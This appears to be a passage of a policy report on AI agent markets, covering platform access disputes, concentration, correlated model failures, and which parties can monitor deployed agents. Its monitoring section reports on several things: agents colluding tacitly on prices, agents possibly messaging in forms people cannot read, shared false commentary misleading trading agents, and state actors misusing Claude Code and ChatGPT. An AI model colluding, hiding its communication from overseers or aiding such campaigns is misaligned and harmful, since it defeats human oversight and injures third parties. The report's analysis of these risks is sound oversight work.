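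WhatsApp is a test of whether owners shut out rival agents. Meta opened WhatsApp's interface for businesses to companies of all sizes in May 2022, and AI companies later began to offer their assistants through it. Microsoft's Copilot arrived in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025, according to Schrepel (2026), *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*. From November 2024, Meta charged nothing for the replies these assistants sent to users. On 15 October 2025, it introduced a policy that banned rival general-purpose assistants from the interface, leaving only Meta AI.

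*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) reports that the Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December. In March 2026 Meta let the rivals back in for a fee, which the Commission judged equivalent in practice to the ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order can last until June 2029 and that Meta said it would appeal. Meta objects that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies can now use a paid product for free. The Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

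The Commission has found only that Meta's conduct breaks competition rules "at first sight", and its investigation continues. But the ban shows that the owner of a messaging service can remove every rival agent by changing its terms. Meta could use the same power to remove a dangerous agent, so WhatsApp is a control point as well as a possible barrier to competition. The order shows that a regulator can reverse such a ban, in this case almost eight months after Meta announced it.

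Large websites can also shut agents out. Amazon has sued Perplexity, arguing that Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, puts user data at risk. In a January 2026 newsletter, the Open Markets Institute warned that agents might succeed because of their connections with large platforms rather than their quality. It proposed that Amazon and similar companies give all agents access on equal terms, with a neutral body setting the security standards.

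The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research group sceptical of broad intervention in digital markets, argues instead that competition between assistants is already strong in *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, written before the June order. ChatGPT became the most popular assistant without a messaging service to promote it. Its share of chatbot traffic then fell from about 86% in the year to March 2025 to roughly 65% in January 2026, as Gemini and others grew. Meta AI still had less than 1%, despite being built into WhatsApp.

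ICLE also argues that integration benefits users. An agent from the company that runs a user's calendar and email can work with both without a complicated setup. Integration can also lower prices, because a single company selling both parts of a product may charge less than two companies that each add their own profit margin. In an American case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta refused to forbid the company from favouring Gemini in its Chrome browser, partly because its competitors promote their own AI products in the same way. ICLE warns that if regulators stop large companies from integrating their agents, they may end up protecting the market leader, OpenAI.

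ChatGPT's success is good evidence that default placement does not decide everything. The Meta AI figure is weaker evidence because it appears to be a share of chatbot traffic. If that means visits to websites, it would miss questions that people ask Meta AI inside WhatsApp, where default placement should have the most effect. ICLE treats Gemini's growth as a sign of competition, but the Open Markets Institute would also predict that growth, because Google owns Android and the leading search engine. The two groups are partly answering different questions. ICLE doubts that any company can turn its existing dominance into dominance of agents, while the institute would also worry about a market shared by three or four giants. If three companies competed vigorously, much of ICLE's case would hold, and regulators would still have three companies to supervise.

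Regulation could weaken this premise, at least in Europe. Bostoen and Krämer (2025) explain in *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI* that the EU's Digital Markets Act already requires the largest operating systems to let users uninstall a preinstalled agent unless it is essential, and to give rival agents the same access to the device as their own. Bologa (2026) describes in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door* how the Commission applied the equal-access duty to Android on 16 July 2026. Google must open eleven features to rivals, including the ability to operate other apps through simulated taps and typing. Rivals may first need a certificate for five of the features, including that one. Google has appealed, and its draft terms are not due until February 2027, so nobody yet knows how much the decision will help smaller suppliers. Even ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*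 accepts that concerns about companies favouring their own services remain important.

### Premise 4: users find it hard to leave

Somebody who has used one agent for a year has probably told it about a food allergy, a difficult client and how they like their reports. The agent can use this history to give better answers, and a new one would have to start again. The Autorité de la concurrence considers the loss of this history significant. Businesses that switch also have to retrain staff and connect the new agent to their systems, and some have contracts that last several years.

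These ties are more to the agent software, which stores the history, than to the model. A large company that sells the travel firm a complete product holds the agent's notes on which hotels overcharge and which guests need a room without stairs. If the firm instead installs its own copy of the software, the notes stay on the office computer, and the firm can switch model providers without losing them. Developers who rent models can also switch easily, as Vercel's customers often do.

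Consumers can now move some of their history from one assistant to another. In March 2026 Anthropic promoted a tool that gives users a request to paste into their old assistant, asking for everything it has stored about them, so that they can copy the answer into Claude. Google introduced a similar feature in France that spring. But the French authority points out that the old supplier could instruct its assistant to refuse such requests. The tools are also designed for people who switch completely, and don't sync memories for people who use two assistants. Users would also have to give a new agent access to their bank account or inbox themselves, because a written summary wouldn't transfer it.

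Many people and businesses avoid depending on one assistant by using several. The authority attributes this to free versions and the variety of specialised agents. Someone who uses both Claude and Gemini can switch between them from one task to the next. This works well for questions but less well for agents that act. Two agents managing the same calendar might both move the same meeting, and each would need its own permissions and record of what the user wants. If people settle on one agent for this reason, their use of several assistants today is little evidence of how easily they could leave it later.

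A supplier can lose market share without losing users, so ChatGPT's falling share does not establish that people leave easily. If a supplier keeps all of its 60 million users while the market grows from 100 million to 150 million, its share drops from 60% to 40%. Measuring lock-in would require following individual users to see how many change their main assistant, and how many try to and give up. Most personal agents for the general public are only a few months old, so it is also early to look for lock-in. It is plausible for agents that manage a person's accounts, but has not yet been clearly shown.

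### If only some of the premises hold

If only premise 1 is true, a few large organisations would run most agents, but they may rent them from dozens of suppliers or build their own. Regulators would have few deployers to inspect, although perhaps no supplier could stop many agents at once.

If premises 2, 3 and 4 are true and premise 1 is false, there could be millions of deployers, nearly all using agents from a handful of companies. This is close to how consumer assistants work today, and this combination has the most evidence. In that case, regulators could reach most agents through their suppliers, even though they could never visit all the deployers.

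Without premise 3, the market could still concentrate, but the winners would more likely be those with an early lead and plenty of money than the companies that control phones and browsers. This could happen if European regulators open Android and WhatsApp while data and running costs still hold back smaller suppliers. Without premise 4, a few suppliers could lead at any given time, but they would have to keep competing for their users, and regulators might have to deal with a different set of companies each year.

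Even if all four premises are true, large suppliers would not control every agent. A small firm that installs its own agent software and runs an open-weight model on its own machine does not need a place on people's phones, and it keeps its own history. If three suppliers shared 98% of all agent activity equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be about 3,200, far above the American threshold for high concentration. Self-hosting firms could still account for the other 2%, and none of the three suppliers could see or stop those firms' agents.

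## The argument that deployment will spread, and what spreads with it

Small firms that run their own agents could become the usual deployers rather than exceptions in a concentrated market. Four premises support this prediction: capable models are cheap, agents help small firms buy services, useful work needs local knowledge, and deployers can switch models. All four are reasons to expect many deployers, but only the first and fourth are reasons to expect many suppliers too.

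### Premise 1: capable models are cheap to rent or free to download

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. In September 2026, the best open-weight model scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a widely used index and cost 30% as much.

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open one. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American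 open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other methods give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the best open and closed models on each day from January to late May 2026 and found an average gap of four months. The gap was six months if the open model's estimated score had to be higher, not just statistically close. Epoch AI warns that even this may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests their developers cannot see in advance and closed labs do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Three months is therefore probably near the low end.

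A lag of a few months hardly matters for a task of fixed difficulty. If a leading model could book hotels reliably in September, an open-weight model that reaches the same ability in December can do it too, because the task has not become harder. Mozilla makes a similar argument about longer tasks, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. It concludes that open-weight and closed models can both do tasks of under eight hours, neither can do tasks of over twelve, and only closed models can do those in between. These cutoffs are too sharp, since Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, succeeds only half the time on twelve-hour tasks. But the gap does seem to affect a limited range of tasks, and that range shifts toward longer tasks as models improve.

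Open models' lag of several months behind closed ones matters more when an agent has an opponent. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on cybersecurity. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a gap of 4 to 7 months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. A firm that defends itself with an open model may face an attacker who rents a better closed one. An agent in a negotiation could also face an opponent running on a better model. Closed models also had a large lead in finding several facts in a very long text. On one such test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%, according to Mozilla.

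Downloading a model is also much cheaper than running it. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. The gap for the travel firm's office computer is therefore probably closer to a year than to 93 days. The firm can avoid the hardware problem by renting an open-weight model from a host, but it then depends on a supplier again. Either way, it can get a model good enough for hotel bookings, so premise 1 is well supported for ordinary work.

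### Premise 2: small firms can buy what large firms organise internally

In Coase's account, the choice between organising work internally and buying it depends on the cost of using the market. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. An agent can request many quotes at once, book the best one and check that the seller delivers. It can also bargain for longer, because it uses computing power instead of a person's working time. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental.

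Large firms would save money too, but small firms may gain more because they have less experience as buyers. Similarly, someone who buys a home once a decade deals with people who sell homes every week. An agent that draws on millions of transactions could give occasional buyers some of the knowledge that sellers have.

Suppose a purchasing department costs €300,000 a year. A tour company with 100,000 bookings pays €3 per booking for it, while a firm with 1,000 bookings would pay €300 per booking and so goes without. If an agent does the same work for €2 per booking, the large company saves €1 per booking, and the small firm gets a service it could not have afforded before.

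But when requests are easy to send, they can overwhelm the people who receive them. Shahidi and colleagues point to job applications, where a tailored cover letter takes almost no effort to write with AI and employers struggle to find the right candidate among so many applications. Hotels that receive thousands of requests from agents might charge for quotes or answer only customers they know, and they are more likely to know large buyers. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't.

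If agents negotiate better with more computing power, large firms could also gain an advantage in bargaining, because a company with more at stake can spend more on computing. Shahidi and colleagues expect diminishing returns, which would limit this advantage. They don't measure how agents affect the size of firms, so premise 2 is still mostly theoretical, as is the opposing view that agents make large organisations cheaper to run. Premise 2 is most plausible for standard purchases, where a small firm can easily check what it got.

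### Premise 3: useful work needs local knowledge and access

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs concerns particular times and places, and that no central planner can gather it all. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents that take part in markets, acting on what they know and responding to prices. The travel firm knows which coach driver is unreliable and which group always arrives late. An agent without that knowledge might book a good hotel for the wrong evening.

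Specialised agents can use such knowledge better than general ones. According to Shahidi and colleagues, an agent built for a single field, such as tax or travel, performs better there and connects more deeply to the relevant systems, but is less useful elsewhere. Companies such as Harvey and Sierra already adapt other developers' models to particular uses.

But agents could also make local knowledge much easier to transfer. *Beyond the Sum* itself lists perfect knowledge sharing among the features that distinguish agents from people. An agent may even notice things that its user never put into words. In an example from Shahidi and colleagues, a home-buying assistant sees that a client keeps choosing houses with large windows near parks. A supplier that learned from many travel firms' agents could pass what it learned on to one large tour company.

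Access is harder to copy than knowledge. A supplier that knew every hotel in Portugal would still need the firm's permission to open the firm's accounts and pay with its card. Someone at the firm must also decide what the agent may do, which makes the firm a deployer. Premise 3 is therefore a good reason to expect many deployers, but they could all connect their files to the same supplier's product.

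### Premise 4: deployers can switch models

Agent software can send each request to a different model, depending on price or difficulty. In Mozilla's survey, half of developers used both open-weight and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. When switching is this easy, the most-used provider can change quickly. Google received the most requests on OpenRouter for 51 weeks, until DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August 2026.

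Customers who can switch suppliers will not necessarily do so. DeepSeek raised its list prices on 16 August, multiplying the price of output tokens by 2.3 to 4.6, but use of its most popular model on OpenRouter still grew rapidly that autumn. This is weak evidence of market power, because DeepSeek may simply have remained cheaper than its rivals. But it shows that a supplier can raise prices sharply and keep growing in a market where customers switch often.

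The switching service can also become a point of control. OpenRouter handles all its customers' calls, whichever model they choose, and could refuse any call. Stripe, a payments company, agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026. A firm can avoid depending on such a service by running the switching software itself. Premise 4 therefore implies weaker model providers, but its effect on suppliers as a whole depends on who runs the switching software.

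### Many deployers with one flaw

Many firms that use the same few models can share those models' faults. Suppose 10,000 deployers each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. If they fail independently, about 100 fail each month. If they all use one model, and that model has a 1% chance each month of a flaw that disables every agent, then no deployer fails in most months, but all 10,000 fail together in about one month out of 100.

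| Arrangement | Average failures a month | Usual month | Chance of at least 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 deployers fail independently | 100 | 80 to 120 failures | Practically zero |
| Ten models with independent flaws, 1,000 deployers each | 100 | No failures (90% of months) | 9.6% |
| One shared model | 100 | No failures (99% of months) | 1%, and then all 10,000 fail |

The average is the same in every row, but a repair service or an insurer that can handle 120 failures a month would cope with only the first of the three arrangements. Large failures are more frequent with ten models than with one, but each nearly always affects only a tenth of the deployers.

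Insurers call this accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says three providers have 80% of the market and warns that a flaw at one of them could quickly reach every application built on its models. It adds that each provider maintains several model families that fail in different ways, which reduces the danger. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses mathematical models with invented parameters to separate local faults from shared ones. In these models, adding agents averages out the local faults but not the shared ones.

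A shared algorithm can do harm even without a flaw of this kind. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm can use its own imperfect ranking or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate remaining. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there are levels of accuracy at which each firm does best to adopt the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet together the firms hire worse people than if neither had adopted it.

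The first condition is that when two separate rankings disagree about who is best, a firm's own first choice is still better on average than its second. The firm that hires second often gets its first choice when the rankings are separate, but never when the firms share one. The second condition is that a firm does better when its rival ranks less accurately, because the rival then more often leaves the best candidate available.

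For example, suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and errors in ranking them follow the Mallows model, a standard model in which larger errors are less likely. If each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, the two hires are worth an average of 4.48 points in total. If both firms switch to the same algorithm, which puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, the total falls to 4.47. The loss is tiny, and a much more accurate algorithm would produce a gain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market, but leaves open how large the losses could be in other models.

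### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using many models protects deployers only if those models fail at different times. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one answered by 349 models and the other by 71. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the 71-model set, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the 349-model set, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

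Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models from different companies. This weakens the case for using several leading models to reduce shared failures.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés for simulated employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the employers used a mixture of language models, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. In another simulation, where each employer could hire one person, employers did best with the latest models. Those models made more similar errors than a random mixture did, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

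Two models may agree on a wrong answer because the question is misleading. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed similar data and adjusted for how difficult each question was and how appealing each wrong answer was. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But they also found that this method can hide real similarity. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, because the method treated whatever those models all got wrong as difficult. The similarity appeared once they added other companies' models. Among 451 mostly open-weight models, some similarity remained between models from the same developer.

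The adjustment for difficulty matters less to people planning for failures than to people studying models. If every model misreads the same ambiguous hotel contract, all the travel firms make the same mistake, whether the cause is the models' training or the contract's wording. The cause does affect the remedy, since changing models might help with a training problem, but ambiguous wording would require a clearer contract.

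Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied actions instead of answers. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared the part of each model's trading that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain. More capable pairs behaved more alike, while having the same provider made no significant difference. For *N* agents whose unexplained behaviour has variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average is:

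(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as more agents join, but the second does not. In the example of 10,000 deployers, a correlation of just 0.1 would raise the standard deviation of monthly failures from about 10 to about 315. For the seven trading models, the part that remained was roughly half of a single model's variance.

Similar behaviour is helpful when agents have good information. In simulated markets, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed true values more closely as language models replaced random traders. They then gave every agent the same false commentary, claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower one. When all the traders were language models, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. These errors came from shared information as well as shared models, so an attacker might mislead many deployers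 through a website that all their agents read. However, the study covered only seven models and one kind of simulated market, which is limited evidence for predictions about hotel bookings.

Models are becoming less alike in some ways. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared text from five families of open-weight models released between 2024 and 2026. Differences between models changed significantly on 21 of 25 measures and grew on 14 of those. These measures concern the text that models write, so they are weak evidence of whether agents fail together. Together, the studies make it unsafe to assume that two leading models will fail independently, but they don't establish how often agents in real use will make the same mistake at the same time.

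### When suppliers spread too

Many firms can deploy agents while only a few supply the models, if renting a model remains much easier than self-hosting one. In Mozilla's survey, open-weight models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers named computing costs (27%), security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%) as challenges more often than poor model performance (17%). A large supplier can handle the first three for its customers. Closed models would also keep their customers if they remain better at the tasks firms pay most for. Shahidi and colleagues expect the supply of agents to become as concentrated as the supply of models if companies need their own models to sell competitive agents.

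Supply would spread as well only if open-weight models stayed within months of the leading models and ran on machines that small firms can afford. Self-hosting would also have to require less technical skill, and several developers would have to keep publishing their weights. That last condition depends on a fairly small group of companies. In August 2026, eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

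Many firms could then control their own agents but still be exposed to the same failure, because one flaw in a popular model could affect every firm that had downloaded it.

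## Monitoring: who can see what agents do

Monitoring means watching agents while they work, in the period between developers' tests before release and the investigations that start after somebody notices harm. If one flaw affects thousands of firms, each firm sees only its own failures, so somebody has to look across all of them.

Tests before release cannot replace monitoring, because the people who deploy an agent also change it. They connect it to new tools, write instructions for it and sometimes retrain the model. A developer can check that a model picks the right hotel on a mock booking site, but not what it will do once a travel firm gives it the company card and every guest's passport details. Investigators also depend on monitoring, since they can only study records that somebody kept at the time.

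### Activity logs and real-time monitoring

Later work on monitoring agents builds on the measures in *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It proposes identifiers, which help trace an agent to its owner, as well as activity logs and real-time monitoring. It assigns the logs and monitoring mainly to the "deployer", meaning a company that runs an agent or a model as a service. In the travel firm's case, the deployer is the supplier, not the firm.

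An activity log records an agent's inputs and outputs, such as the employee's request, the pages the agent read and the reservation it submitted. It can include every step or only important ones, such as large payments. Logs are most useful for detecting harm that builds up slowly. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them and decides whom to hire. Each decision may look reasonable, and a bias might show only when somebody compares decisions across many companies over a long time, so the logs may have to be kept after the agent is no longer in use.

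In real-time monitoring, software checks each action as the agent takes it, because people would be too slow. The software can block the action or hold it until the user confirms, much as a bank holds a suspicious card payment. This works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted tools. The software can also track the combined activity of many agents. For example, it could detect a hundred thousand agents moving their owners' savings to another bank in the same hour, which might be a concern even though one agent doing so would not be.

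Real-time monitoring does not require logs, because a filter can check a message and then discard it. Chan and colleagues found that some cloud companies already offered business customers automatic abuse checks without lasting logs, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. These customers get more privacy, but nobody can later search their messages for patterns the filter wasn't designed to detect.

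Automatic checks also raise false alarms. Suppose a model provider has a million accounts, and criminals run 100 of them. Its filter flags 90% of the criminal accounts and one in a thousand of the rest. The filter therefore flags 90 criminal accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts are innocent. The provider can suspend every flagged account and cut off a thousand legitimate customers, or it can have employees read what those customers' agents were doing.

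Individual companies have adopted these measures more readily than groups of companies have. Agent software already commonly kept logs in 2024, and the large model providers now screen for abuse and ban accounts. Yet Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) described visibility into agents as limited. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which 24 providers have signed, lists incident-monitoring tools among possible safeguards but does not require them, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out.

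### Five possible observers

If the travel firm runs its own copy of the agent software on a rented server and pays a model provider for each call, five parties could observe part of what the agent does.

| Observer | What it can record | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text of every call and reply, for this firm and thousands of others | Whether a booking was right; what the agent does through other providers |
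| Host of the server | Account holder, computing power used, network connections | What the agent is for, unless the host inspects the server's contents |
| Maker of the agent software | Whatever installed copies report back, perhaps only their version number | Nearly everything else |
| Deployer | Every step of its own agents, and the results: invoices, complaints, missing rooms | Whether other firms have the same problem |
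| Counterparty (booking site, hotel, bank) | Requests to its own service and their effects there | What the firm asked for; what the agent does elsewhere |

The model provider and the deployer each have information the other lacks. Suppose an update to the model doubles the rate of bookings with a wrong date, from 2 to 4 in every 1,000. A firm that makes 100 bookings a month would have no wrong dates in 82% of months before the update and 67% after it, so it probably wouldn't notice the change. Across 10,000 similar firms, the monthly total would rise from about 2,000 to about 4,000, too large an increase to be chance. The provider processed all one million bookings but doesn't know which dates were wrong. The firms find out when their guests arrive, but each has too few cases to see a trend.

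An observer may also have good reasons not to look. Model providers compete for business customers who want confidentiality, and Chan and colleagues found that some customers could have the safety filters turned off. Similarly, few companies would rent a server if they expected the host to read its contents. Chan and colleagues suggest that hosts could instead ask customers with very large deployments to prove that they monitor their agents. That might work for a customer with fifty thousand agents, but a ten-person travel firm uses too little computing power to attract attention.

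The maker of self-hosted software could program each copy to report what its agent does. But people often choose to host software themselves because they don't want anyone else to have that information, and they could remove the reporting from an open-source program. A small open-source project may also have nobody to read the reports.

Deployers have the most to gain from monitoring agents, since they bear the consequences of the agents' mistakes. But they bought the agents to save time, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that human oversight is costly and removes some of the benefit of letting an agent work independently. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect real-time human oversight to be impossible in many cases, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant.

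The law so far adds little pressure to monitor agents. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of "high-risk" systems to monitor them, but Gardhouse and colleagues read this as a duty to observe passively and to suspend the system if a risk appears. The system's maker must build in oversight measures or specify them, but it is unclear whether the deployer must carry them out. These rules will not apply before December 2027, and an agent that books hotels would probably not count as high-risk.

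Counterparties have their own reasons to keep logs, which help them stop abuse and improve their services, but they mostly look for things that harm them. If the agent reserves eighteen rooms in the wrong month, the booking site still earns its commission. The site may not know that an agent made the reservation, because some agents click through web pages as a person would.

### When two organisations are involved

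A company that runs all the agents involved in a task can read all their logs. But when its agent deals with another company's agent, each company's logs and monitoring cover only its own side. Reid and colleagues call this problem cross-organisational opacity. Suppose the travel firm's agent and a hotel's agent agree on a "deadline" of 1 May. The firm's software uses that word for the last day to cancel, and the hotel's uses it for the last day to pay. Both logs record a successful agreement, so someone would need to read them together to find the mistake.

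Some harm is invisible even to a company that examines its own agents closely. Reid and colleagues describe sellers on an online marketplace who each use an agent to set prices. Every agent learns that rivals match a price cut and often follow a price rise. Prices settle well above the competitive level, although the agents never exchange messages and nobody told them to collude. Each seller sees only its own agent responding sensibly to the market, but the marketplace operator sees everyone's prices, so it can spot the pattern and suspend the agents.

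On the open internet, no one can see agents' activity as a marketplace operator can. The agents may belong to many people and organisations, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that no single party may have access to the state of the whole system. Reid and colleagues found that the infrastructure to monitor whole populations of agents in such settings does not yet exist. They think independent organisations might pool partial data, but the methods are at an early stage and no institution has taken on this work.

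Companies that agree on common rules can make their logs easier to combine. Each company can also add a cryptographic signature to its record of what its agents did, so that it can't change the record undetected after a dispute begins. The signature proves only that the company committed to the record, not that the record is true. Even a complete and accurate record might be of little use if agents start to write to each other in compressed forms that people can't read. Reid and colleagues consider this a risk because such messages could be more efficient.

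If a few companies supply most of the models, that could close part of this gap. When the travel firm's agent and the hotel's agent use the same provider's model, the provider receives both sides of the exchange. It could in principle notice that the two sides understand "deadline" differently, which neither company can do alone. But it would have to match the two customers' data, and their contracts might not allow that.

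### What model providers have found

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used the agent to try to break into about thirty companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. In the ten days after it noticed the activity, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

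Monitoring by the deployer would not have helped here, because the deployer was the attacker. Each target could at best detect the attempt on its own systems. The provider could connect about thirty attempts because they all used its model, even though the attackers disguised the purpose of the work. This is an advantage of having many agents depend on one supplier.

The case also shows how much the public relies on what the provider reports. Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, and a day later corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders could hardly have checked either version without Anthropic's logs. A report about a campaign that Anthropic caught also can't indicate how many it missed. Anthropic caught this one only after some of the break-ins had succeeded, and it acknowledges that it can see only how people use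 Claude.

A year later, OpenAI's investigation of two influence operations depended on an unusual kind of evidence, Russian operators' reports to their superiors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says the Russ operators mostly used ChatGPT to write these reports, which described activities that OpenAI could not otherwise have seen, including a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that much of the centre's published material was written without AI by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they worked for.

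OpenAI therefore learned about outside events from its users' descriptions, which it still had to check. It found that the operators had taken credit for some events they had nothing to do with. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT more directly, to help publish almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented authors. OpenAI thought a commercial firm might be running that campaign for a client. It could not identify the firm, but it banned the accounts.

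This is good evidence that a provider can discover hidden activity, but weaker evidence about agents, since people seem to have used ChatGPT mainly as a writing tool. An agent running a similar campaign would probably reveal more to its model provider, even if it never described its achievements to a superior, because it would have to send the model a description of each step.

Providers also miss what their users do elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that malicious users increasingly combine several companies' models. One operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says that a lead from WhatsApp exposed a group of scammers in Cambodia, and that OpenAI then passed further information to other companies and the authorities. Monitoring depends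 more on this kind of sharing when deployers use many suppliers.

### Agents that no provider can see

None of this monitoring would have been possible if the operators had run an open-weight model on their own machines. In 2024, Chan and colleagues could reasonably expect much agent activity to go through suppliers' services, because the most capable models were available only there. Open-weight models now lag those models by only months. Most users still seem to run them through a host, which could monitor the calls. But a group that loses its accounts with one provider has a reason to switch to a model that nobody else can monitor, even if it is somewhat less capable.

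Chan and colleagues suggest relying on hosts and counterparties in such cases. Hosts could look for unusually large deployments on the machines they rent out, but this would not help with a group that owns its hardware. Counterparties such as banks and websites could refuse agents that don't meet certain standards, wherever the model runs. This would work better for payments than for break-ins, because attackers don't need the target's agreement.

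### Privacy and the power of the observer

A travel firm's agent booking a group tour may send its model provider the guests' names, a child's allergy and the price at which the firm would walk away. Chan and colleagues argue that if agents do much of what people now do themselves, information about the agents is almost the same as information about the people. Agents may even be easier to watch than people, because their activity passes through a central supplier. Governments could demand this information, and thieves could steal it. Chan and colleagues make the same point about hosts. A handful of companies provide most rented computing power, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society.

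As one remedy, Chan and colleagues suggest giving each party only the least detailed information it needs, whether totals, records without names or records that identify people. A regulator might receive the monthly number of failed bookings but need an independent adjudicator's approval to see the names of the people involved. The US commodity markets regulator already collects identifying information only from traders above a certain size.

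This works well for finding a common fault, for which totals are often enough, but less well against deliberate misuse. Anthropic could not have banned the espionage accounts or warned the targets from totals alone, since it needed to know which accounts were involved and whom they were attacking. Stricter privacy rules would therefore make such misuse harder to stop, though a society might still accept them to avoid giving a few companies a view of everyone's affairs.

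Monitoring can also make suppliers more powerful. If banks and booking sites accepted only agents from certified suppliers, users would have to choose one of those suppliers, even if the supplier's logging was invasive or its agents worked poorly in the user's language. Chan and colleagues propose starting with voluntary standards and free software that lets people who run their own agents meet those standards. They would also limit any requirements to riskier services and to business use, especially by larger firms.

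### Models used only inside the company that made them

When an AI company uses its own model for its own research, it can be the model provider, the maker of the agent software and the deployer at once, and sometimes the host too. Counterparties see nothing of the agent's activity unless it contacts someone outside the company. Chan and colleagues count such internal use as deployment, and suggest that visibility matters particularly when an organisation with a crucial function, such as a bank or cloud provider, builds and runs its own agents.

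Keeping a model internal prevents criminals from renting it, but also keeps it away from customers, counterparties and outside researchers who might notice that something is wrong. The model may still have access to the company's own code and computers. If the company's monitors found a serious problem, the company itself would have to decide whether to act, and acting might mean halting work that depends on the model.

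European rules give regulators only a partial view. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a provider must notify the EU's AI Office when it expects a model in training to reach the threshold for "systemic risk". But the detailed safety report isn't due until the provider puts the model on the market, so a model that never goes on sale may never require one. Even a full report would describe the tests and safeguards at one point in time, and only the company would be watching what the model did each day.

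## Identifying agents and registering their owners

An observer can see harmful activity without knowing who is behind it. OpenAI banned the accounts behind an Iranian influence campaign without learning which firm ran it. A hotel that receives eighteen phantom reservations has even less information: a name someone typed into a form, a card that may belong to somebody else, and an internet address that several users may share. More detailed activity logs would not help much, because an agent's behaviour doesn't show who owns it. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that behaviour isn't even a reliable way to recognise the same agent twice, since one prompt can lead to different actions on different runs.

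### Identifiers, owners, permissions and registers

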